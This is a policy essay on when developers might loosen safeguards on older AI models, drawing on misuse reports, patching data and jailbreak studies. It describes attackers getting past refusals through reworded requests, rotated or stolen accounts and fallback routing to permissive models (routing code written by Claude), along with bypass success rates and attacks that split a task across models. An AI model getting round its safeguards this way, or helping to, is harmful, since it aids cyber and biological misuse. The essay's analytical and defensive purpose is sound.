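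These numbers are invented. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that real safeguards vary greatly between companies and between risk domains, and that some are well hardened while others are quick and cheap to break. The example therefore doesn't apply to a rival model with weak safeguards, although that model's owner can still repair its filter.

Treating open-weight models as unguarded can also overstate what attackers have gained, because retraining a model to remove its safeguards sometimes damages its general ability too. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, one model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. It complied with harmful requests, but its advice would have been poor. The results for gpt-oss suggest that a careful attacker can usually avoid this damage, but others may not notice it.

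Large models are also difficult to run. According to Maier, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, about 58 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs 4 gigabytes. But attackers can rent hardware or pay someone else to host a model, and 10a Labs describes a company that openly sells access to models without refusals.

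## Which models do attackers use, according to recorded misuse?

If unguarded models are this easy to get, we would expect attackers to abandon guarded ones. Saxe (2026) argues similarly in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams will monitor and block them, when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

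In most of the misuse cases that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026, attackers kept returning to closed models, often through stolen accounts. Some used other models for work that the closed ones refused. But companies that run closed models wrote most of these reports, and they can't see attackers who have stopped using their models.

### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic reported an extortion campaign by a single criminal. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate almost every part of the attacks, including deciding what to steal. *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025) reports 17 victims within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and ransom demands of more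 than $500,000.

That November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations and breached a few. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, though some researchers cautioned that outsiders had validated little of this. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's current models, so both attackers were using models at or near the frontier. Anthropic detected both attackers on its own service and didn't report any use of open-weight models.

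Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used Claude at every stage. They stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Microsoft described one of their methods separately in July 2026.

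In another case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude for a month in spring 2026, entirely through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then published a search service that let anyone look up by name people affiliated with the targeted movement.

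The fifth case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described teams running the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI found matching posts online, but hardly anyone had seen them. A smear campaign doesn't need a frontier model, so the operators could get most of what ChatGPT refused to provide elsewhere.

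In the sixth case, nobody has named the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that criminals had planned a mass attack using a software flaw unknown to the program's makers. Google found the attack code first and may have prevented its use. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, based on how the code was written. It doesn't believe the model was its own, Gemini.

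Anthropic's 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one attempt at distillation, none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. Fable's absence is weak evidence either that the stricter safeguards on those models work or that attackers are content with less capable ones, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the period. Until June, the Opus models were the best that Anthropic offered to everyone.

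### Why attackers stay

Saxe's prediction assumes that monitoring is a serious obstacle for attackers. It is a much smaller one when they use someone else's account. The owner of a stolen key gets the bill, and the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer. If the developer blocks the key, the attacker loses only the effort of stealing it. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, for example, ran attacks for about three weeks using a key stolen from one victim.

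Attackers who don't steal access often buy it or use automated tools to get it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked groups using tools that register accounts automatically, or pool many accounts across Gemini, Claude and OpenAI. Demand for access is strong enough that some criminals defraud others who want it. Anthropic found a group selling cheap "Claude" access that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

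These attackers seem to want the best model they can get, even when a weaker one would do. The Claude models of summer 2025 were good enough to help extort money from 17 organisations. If the lags of six to ten months that AISI measured for that year's open-weight models held, people could download a similarly capable model by about spring 2026. Yet that spring the French-speaking activist was still using Claude through stolen keys.

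The model capability that hackers need keeps rising, perhaps because defenders also improve. An attacker with access to the newest closed model has little use for last year's. The older model is more useful to someone whose requests the newer one refuses.

### What attackers do after a refusal or a ban

Many attackers first try to get around a model's safeguards instead of switching to another model. In Anthropic's cases, the operators of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform negotiated softer wording after Claude refused, and kept building. A Bangladeshi producer of fake news rotated through 29 accounts.

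The clearest evidence of switching between models comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced it to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days and began routing biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

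So the platform switched models one request at a time and kept Claude for everything else. This supports part of the argument for relaxing, since people Claude refused did go elsewhere. It doesn't show that they got equally good help there, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models were open-weight. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

In a second biology case, a researcher in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude spent several weeks using it to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, which was about a year old, and moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have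 given.

The researcher fell back on the older, less guarded model. If Anthropic had by then loosened the biology filters on a more capable old model, the researcher could have used that one. The researcher also hid behind American servers to reach a year-old Claude model, even though open-weight models with strong biology scores, such as gpt-oss-120b, had been available since the previous August.

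Some users move to models on their own machines, and then a ban achieves little. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a locally run model to write reports on individuals. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work with Claude but didn't affect the platform.

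Reports of users mixing models date back to at least February 2025, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users apparently based in China who had used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American developer. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described the use of several models as increasingly common. Publicly available attack frameworks, which coordinate several AI agents, should make this easier because a user can often change the underlying model in the settings. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-backed and criminal groups are increasingly adopting such frameworks.

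### Models inside malware and criminal services

Some malware contacts an AI model while it runs, so investigators can sometimes see which model its author chose. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes three programs that call Gemini. One of them, PROMPTSPY, runs on Android phones and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that was well behind the frontier by 2026. Malware doesn't need the best model available to read a phone's screen, so AI developers can't assume that criminals have no interest in their smaller models.

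Some such malware uses open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported a program called LAMEHUG, which it linked to the Russian group APT28. LAMEHUG used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off the attackers' access even though the model's weights were public.

Criminal AI services can also mislead customers about which models they use. Google found that one, Xanthorox, was advertised as an independent model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Advertisements for "uncensored" criminal AI are therefore poor evidence that criminals have moved to open-weight models.

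### Sexual images: where unguarded models did the harm early

Fake sexual images of real people follow Saxe's prediction more closely. Stability AI published the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and by early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk from open image models to be considerable. People making these images did not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up with the frontier, because a passable likeness is enough to hurt the victim and they need neither a laboratory nor a way past a defender.

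For a harm like this, the date when an unguarded model becomes good enough matters more than the date when it matches the best closed model. The safeguards on closed image services could stop only people who didn't know about the unguarded alternative or were unwilling to install it.

In January 2026, more than three years after Stable Diffusion's release, users of the social network X used its built-in AI, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women from ordinary photographs. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. Anyone determined to make such images could already have done so at home, but a popular service with weak restrictions made it effortless. The share of would-be abusers who already had an alternative, a term in the earlier formula, was evidently still well below 1. This is the best available evidence against relaxing a widely used model's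 restrictions just because an unguarded equivalent exists.

### What the record misses

Anthropic finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement staff, tips from partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. The first two depend on seeing what users do, which isn't possible when a model runs on an attacker's own computer. Victims may discover the attack, but stolen data usually carries no trace of which model helped steal it. Google could tell that AI had helped with the criminals' attack code in May, but couldn't identify the model.

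Even the known uses of self-hosted models mostly came to light through closed ones:

| Who used a self-hosted or open-weight model | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|
| Chinese influence operators (by their own account) | One of them used ChatGPT to edit reports |
| The Malian surveillance platform | Its builder used Claude to write the software |
| A Chinese military researcher building targeting software | The researcher used Claude alongside the self-hosted model |
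| The authors of LAMEHUG | Ukrainian defenders examined the malware |

The first three would probably have stayed invisible to AI companies if they had used only their own machines.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, half using closed models and half using downloaded ones. Investigators identify 20% of the first group and 1% of the second.

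| | Attackers using closed models | Attackers using downloaded models | Recorded cases (closed, downloaded) | Closed share of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 500 | 100, 5 | 95% |
| After 400 switch | 100 | 900 | 20, 9 | 69% |

After the switch, nine in ten attackers use downloaded models, but closed models still account for most of the recorded cases. The main visible change is that total recorded cases fall from 105 to 29. The sign of switching to look for is therefore a drop in recorded misuse of closed models, after allowing for changes in detection and in the number of users.

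Published counts aren't yet enough to answer this question. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But one person can hold many accounts, as the Bangladeshi producer did with 29, and a single year's total doesn't show a trend. Anthropic also says that it chose its published case studies because they were notable and novel, so they aren't representative. And the companies have an interest in showing that their monitoring catches people.

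AI also didn't cause all of the recorded harm, since some of the victims would have been attacked without it. Saxe reads the companies' reports and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as showing that AI has mostly improved existing methods. Anthropic partly agrees, saying the attacks were familiar kinds but needed far less labour.

### Using misuse records to time a relaxation

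Recorded misuse gives developers a reason not to loosen cyber restrictions automatically on the day a comparable open-weight model appears. Attackers with other options kept seeking out closed models, and a loosened one would presumably attract some of them. It is unclear how many it would attract, or for how long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, in late August 2026, just as the period covered by Anthropic's report ended. Earlier cases can't show how attackers respond to a downloadable model that capable.

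A developer has better evidence in its own logs. Suppose its filters on an old model stop 200 serious misuse attempts per month before an open-weight model of similar capability is released, and 20 per month half a year later, while ordinary use stays level. Many attackers have probably gone elsewhere, and the filters are now preventing less misuse. The developer would have to check that the attackers hadn't moved to its newer model or learned to evade detection. If the number stays near 200, the old model still attracts people who could use something else. The developer can make this comparison only while it monitors the old model, which is a reason to loosen the filters before reducing the monitoring.

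### Why the lack of a biological attack tells us little

None of these reports records a biological attack carried out with AI's help. Anthropic says its five biology cases are not evidence that such an attack is imminent. However, the lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a common crime such as theft.

Three years without a catastrophic attack are 99.7% likely if the chance of one is 0.1% a year, and 94.1% likely if it is 2% a year. Seeing three such years therefore raises the odds of the lower estimate over the higher one by a factor of only about 1.06. Yet if an attack would kill a million people, the two estimates differ by 19,000 expected deaths a year. The relevant record is also shorter than three years, because in 2025 Anthropic was still confident that some of its models fell well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled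 user with dangerous research.

Password theft is so common that a developer could loosen a filter, watch the results for a few months and tighten it again if thefts rose. If the developer loosened a biology filter too early, the first clear sign could be an epidemic. A decision about an old model's biology safeguards therefore has to be based on tests of what the model and its alternatives can do, and on attempts that fall short of an attack, such as the chikungunya and bird flu cases.

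## Should restrictions on use loosen once defenders have had time to prepare?

A developer could also relax an old model's restrictions because the likely victims have become harder to hurt. Restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and defenders can use the delay to repair software, install detection systems or train staff. Once they have done so, the restrictions prevent much less harm, even if no other developer has matched the model.

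This is a better argument than the one based on rivals' models, but it works only if defenders have finished preparing. In 2026, even some of the best-prepared defenders had not finished.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this delay an "adaptation buffer" in 2025. She argued that nobody can stop a capability from spreading for long, but that society usually gets some warning because a few leading developers reach it first. Pilz, Heim and Brown explained the pattern in 2023. As chips and algorithms improve, training a model to a given level costs less, so more developers can afford it. The same improvements let the developers with the most computing power train even better models, so they tend to stay ahead.

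Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). As training gets cheaper, a rule that restricts every model above a fixed level of ability would cover more and more small developers, and one day perhaps private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think that restricting only the models near the frontier may stay practical for longer, provided that society also adapts to the capabilities that have already spread.

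Adaptation here means reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. Defenders can make harmful use more difficult, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, a company can hide its employees' contact details, teach employees to recognise such emails, and keep false documents on its servers to mislead anyone who steals files.

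In the earlier formula, a comparable model raises *a*, the share of attackers who already have an alternative. Better defences instead lower *p*, the chance that an attacker with an unguarded model succeeds. Suppose none of the same 100 would-be attackers has an alternative yet, and better defences cut *p* from 2% to 0.8% and the chance of success without a model from 0.5% to 0.4%. Relaxing the safeguards then adds 0.4 expected successes instead of 1.5. The total number of expected successes without any safeguards falls from 2.0 to 0.8, whereas the spread of comparable models leaves it at 2.0.

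Defences don't improve just because time passes. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people learned to be careful around cars.

### How Anthropic used the delay

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 because it expected other models to gain the same ability to build attacks. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before malicious actors had anything similar. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security) reports that the programme, Project Glasswing, grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June.

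Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, benefited greatly from early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In an announcement quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla says that an earlier Claude model led to 22 security fixes in one Firefox release and that Mythos Preview led to 271 in another. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months together. Early access was only part of the reason, since Mozilla says in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it had also become much better at directing the models and filtering their output.

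Yet Anthropic cited stronger safeguards, not this progress, to justify the public release in June. It set no target for how many flaws defenders should fix, or how many users should install the fixes, before the release. The filters also kept the dangerous part of the capability from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says the model performs nearly the same on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers blocked requests.

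Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced looser general filters for a model it had already replaced. The closest case is Fable 5, which received a more accurate biology classifier in August, shortly before Fable 5.1 replaced it.

Fable 5.1 came with looser cyber rules. Anyone may now ask it to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software, because attackers are more likely to need those searches. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, and that these had been a major complaint among developers. One company founder told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason customers wanted to rely less on Claude.

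Treating source code and compiled programs differently makes sense for a company's private software, because normally only the owner has the source code. It gives defenders less of an advantage with open-source software such as Firefox, whose code anyone can read. But Fable 5.1 still blocks requests to turn a flaw into a working attack, so it would help an attacker only with finding the flaw.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

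In August 2026, OpenAI gave approved defenders two tiers of looser access because it thought defenders were not ready. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says defenders have a "narrowing window to prepare" before attackers use AI at scale. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model at the time, without the filters that screen the public's cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks.

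The tiers differ greatly on the riskiest work. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the filters for Blue raised this to only 2.0%, because the model's trained refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue is therefore a modest relaxation for everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Red removes nearly all the restrictions for a smaller group.

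Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber just days after delaying its stronger model, Astra, over its hacking ability. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6-Cyber reached its High threshold but not its Critical threshold, which it suspected Astra had reached. OpenAI relaxed its rules on the weaker model only for people it had checked, and left the public's filters on GPT-5.6 Sol in place.

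The safety of trusted access depends on those checks. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and requires legally binding commitments. From September it also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a sensible precaution because attackers often steal accounts.

A programme that people must apply to join can easily miss the organisations that need the most help. To reach them, OpenAI lets security and consulting firms such as CrowdStrike and Accenture use its models on their customers' behalf, without giving those customers direct access (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Anthropic does something similar with Claude Security, a code-scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all its large business customers. A small hospital that uses neither service benefits only indirectly, when a supplier fixes the software it runs.

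### Firefox after the head start

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mozilla publishes many Firefox fixes in the browser's source code before it sends them to users, and each fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

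Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment, so a newcomer couldn't repeat the result for $1,000 at first. A successful criminal group could easily afford that initial $100,000, though, and would then spend little on each later attack.

Firefox was about as well prepared as any program. Its developers had early access to Mythos Preview, had fixed hundreds of flaws and were releasing updates every week. If a developer had decided in April that five months was enough time, it would have loosened its restrictions in September, just as GLM-5.3, a free model, was breaking one Firefox version after another. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, even though Chrome had had the same number of months to prepare and Epoch spent about as much on attacking it. Ament and colleagues warn that better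 instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed against Chrome.

The Firefox result also shows that fixing more flaws can briefly increase the danger. If Mozilla makes 30 security fixes a month and each is public for 19 days before users can get it, about 19 undelivered fixes are visible at any time. At April's rate of 423 a month, there would be about 268. Weekly releases might cut the average wait to three or four days, which would still leave around 50. These figures are rough, and most fixes won't lead to a working attack. Still, software makers probably have to deliver fixes faster as AI helps them find more flaws.

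Even a week may be too slow, because GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each attack and 12 hours for the fastest. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder.

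### From available to installed

Users stay exposed until they install the fix. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic say that targets have largely lost the protection this kind of delay gave them. In a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws that already had patches, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 21 Windows patches, at about $2,000 each, without seeing the source code. It would have finished all eight before any computer on a typical Windows update schedule had received the fixes.

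Companies are much slower than this. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which the median time to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to build an exploit. A company that took 43 days to patch would have been exposed for 13 days. If attackers now need two days, the same company is exposed for 41 days, and it would have to patch within 15 days to bring its exposure back to 13.

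Some equipment can't be patched that quickly. Factories may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown, and hospitals may depend on a device's manufacturer for new software. Xiao and colleagues expect such systems to become even more exposed as attacks get cheaper.

### Does restriction hurt defenders more than attackers?

Saxe argues that developers shouldn't make most defenders wait in the first place. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. In his view, skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so they have less to gain from better AI, while defenders are losing and have strong reasons to adopt it quickly. He would make frontier cyber capabilities widely available through closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

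The drawbacks he describes are real. In Axios' September report on Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses. Mozilla's experience shows how much a capable defender can do with a better model. A restriction that keeps many other software makers from doing the same leaves many flaws for whoever later gets a model without safeguards to exploit.

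However, AI can help unskilled attackers even if it adds little for experts. Epoch designed its Firefox experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Saxe's observation that AI had not yet caused a crisis dates from July, before GLM-5.3 was released, when attackers had weaker free models. The misuse reports also show that attackers kept using closed models despite the monitoring that he expects to drive them away.

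Finding flaws faster also doesn't help an organisation that is slow to repair them. Saxe wants defenders to use AI to clear a backlog of basic weaknesses, such as out-of-date software and accounts protected only by a password. Fixes for these have existed for years, so lack of access to a frontier model can't be the main reason they remain. AI may reduce the labour, but someone still has to approve the change and take the system offline.

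Saxe's argument is most convincing for tasks like checking one's own code, especially when the owner can release a fix within days. Anthropic's decision to let everyone search source code for flaws fits this reasoning. The argument is much weaker for writing exploits against equipment that its owners can't update. It also doesn't justify ending monitoring, since his proposal depends on monitoring.

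### Defences that take years

Preparing for a biological threat takes much longer than installing a software update. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

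Defenders can also try to stop an attacker from getting the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The US government published voluntary guidance on this in 2010, and in 2024 the White House was still writing rules to steer federally funded laboratories towards suppliers that screen. This kind of work takes far longer than a few months. If an open-weight model matches an older model in virology within that time, most of the defences will be about where they were when the older model came out.

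High coverage also protects less in biology than in software. A patch installed on 90% of computers stops attackers from using the flaw it fixes against those machines, but if 90% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. A developer that wants to rely on screening would need to know how easily a buyer can find such a supplier.

Restrictions can slow down defenders here too, since limiting a model's knowledge of virology may hinder scientists who fight diseases, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Trusted access addresses this better than loosening restrictions for everyone, because vaccine researchers are relatively easy to identify and the public has little need for detailed help with dangerous viruses. Anthropic already relaxes some of Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for researchers it has vetted.

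### Measuring whether defences are in place

Verizon's figure for the median time companies took to patch rose by 11 days after 2024, so a developer that relied only on elapsed time would have wrongly assumed that patching was improving. It would do better to choose a few measures of defenders' preparedness for each risk domain and check them before loosening the related restriction.

| Defence | Recent pace | What a developer could check |
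|---|---|---|
| Browser updates | Weekly releases for Firefox and Chrome | Days between a public fix and its installation by 90% of users |
| Patches in companies | Median of 43 days for critical flaws in 2025 | Share of critical flaws still open after two weeks |
| Medical and industrial equipment | Often tied to scheduled shutdowns or the manufacturer | Share of devices that can still receive updates |
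| DNA screening | Years | Share of orders that suppliers screen, and how many suppliers don't |
| Vaccines | Eleven months to the first authorisation for Covid-19 | Time from a new genome to the first doses, and how many people could get them |

The number of flaws defenders find is a poor measure of how prepared they are. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, all of which could let an attacker gain greater control of a computer. Those discoveries protect people only once the makers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

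For cyber risks, a developer can also test its old model directly against current defences. Anthropic's usual Firefox test instead gives a model flaws from Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed, and leaves out some of the browser's protections. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, which is strong evidence of the model's ability but reveals little about how safe Firefox users are today. Epoch's experiment was more useful here because it tested attacks on each version as users received it. A developer could run its old model the same way, with the safeguards off, against the latest versions of widely used software. If the model kept failing where it had once succeeded, and most users had installed those versions, the developer would have good evidence for loosening some cyber restrictions. A failed test is still weaker evidence than a successful one, since a determined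 attacker may find a better method than the testers did.

Biology has no safe equivalent of attacking the latest version of a browser, but developers can pay for checks on particular defences. For instance, independent testers could place harmless orders that should trigger DNA suppliers' screening and record how many suppliers flag them.

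## Can an old model become more dangerous, and how long should it be monitored?

A model can become more dangerous after release even though its weights stay the same. People find better ways to use the model and new ways past its safeguards, and they can pair it with other models that didn't exist when its developer tested it. A developer that relies on the original test results when it relaxes a safeguard may therefore underestimate what the model can now do.

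### Better tools draw out more ability

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) analysed fourteen ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to browse the web or picking the best of many attempts. It measured each improvement by how much more computing power training would have needed to get the same result. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3, which is 26 times larger, on tests of facts and mathematics.

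The extra training typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, so many people who couldn't afford to train a frontier model could afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers. A gain on one kind of test often didn't carry over to others.

Later work found similar gains in hacking. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used eight chip-hours, or $32 at the rental price assumed earlier, to raise an AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting point. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of work on a leading model's scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools. The new scaffold raised the model's score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

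People can also let a model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave unchanged models far more tokens than usual and let them submit several answers.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
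| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3, which was then about a year old. But older models often stopped improving sooner. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models in the FrontierMath test, levelled off earlier than their successors generally did. A bigger budget can therefore make an old model more capable without helping it catch up with new ones.

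Better tools usually work with open-weight models too, so they can raise an old model's absolute risk without raising its marginal risk. If a new scaffold raises the scores of both the old model and its open-weight equivalent by ten points, attackers have no new reason to prefer the old model. The gain matters more if the old model originally tested just below a capability threshold and was therefore given few safeguards.

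### Safeguards need upkeep

Once someone publishes a way past a model's safeguards, every later attacker can try it. The developer has to fix the problem on each model it still offers, while its staff are probably busy with a newer one.

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) describes journalists' tests of one bypass on several OpenAI models. The bypass failed all 20 times on GPT-5, which was then two months old, but worked 93% of the time on o4-mini, which was released in April and was still available in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. Age can't explain the whole difference, because the bypass also worked 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.

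AISI found a similar difference between two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts got past the first system's biology safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both.

Other comparisons show no decline with age. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and found none that worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found none for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The results for xAI's Grok were mixed. Testers found ten biology bypasses in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many bypasses as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

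*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used automated attacks to make three Anthropic models comply with 7,826 harmful requests. On the two kinds of attack used against all three, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest. However, Franco used a newer AI model to attack Fable 5.1, because the one from the first round was no longer the strongest available. The better attacker may explain some of the difference, and it might also do better against the two older models.

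How well a model's safeguards are maintained therefore seems to matter more than the model's age. Once a developer has built an external filter for a new model, it can use the same filter on older ones, so protecting them needn't take much more work. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to maintain, because the developer has to retrain the old model to change them.

### Old models in new combinations

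An attacker can use a well-guarded model for a harmful task without breaking its safeguards. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split each harmful task in two, giving the difficult but harmless part to a frontier model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refused. One experiment used 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model they used, completed none of them alone.

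| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

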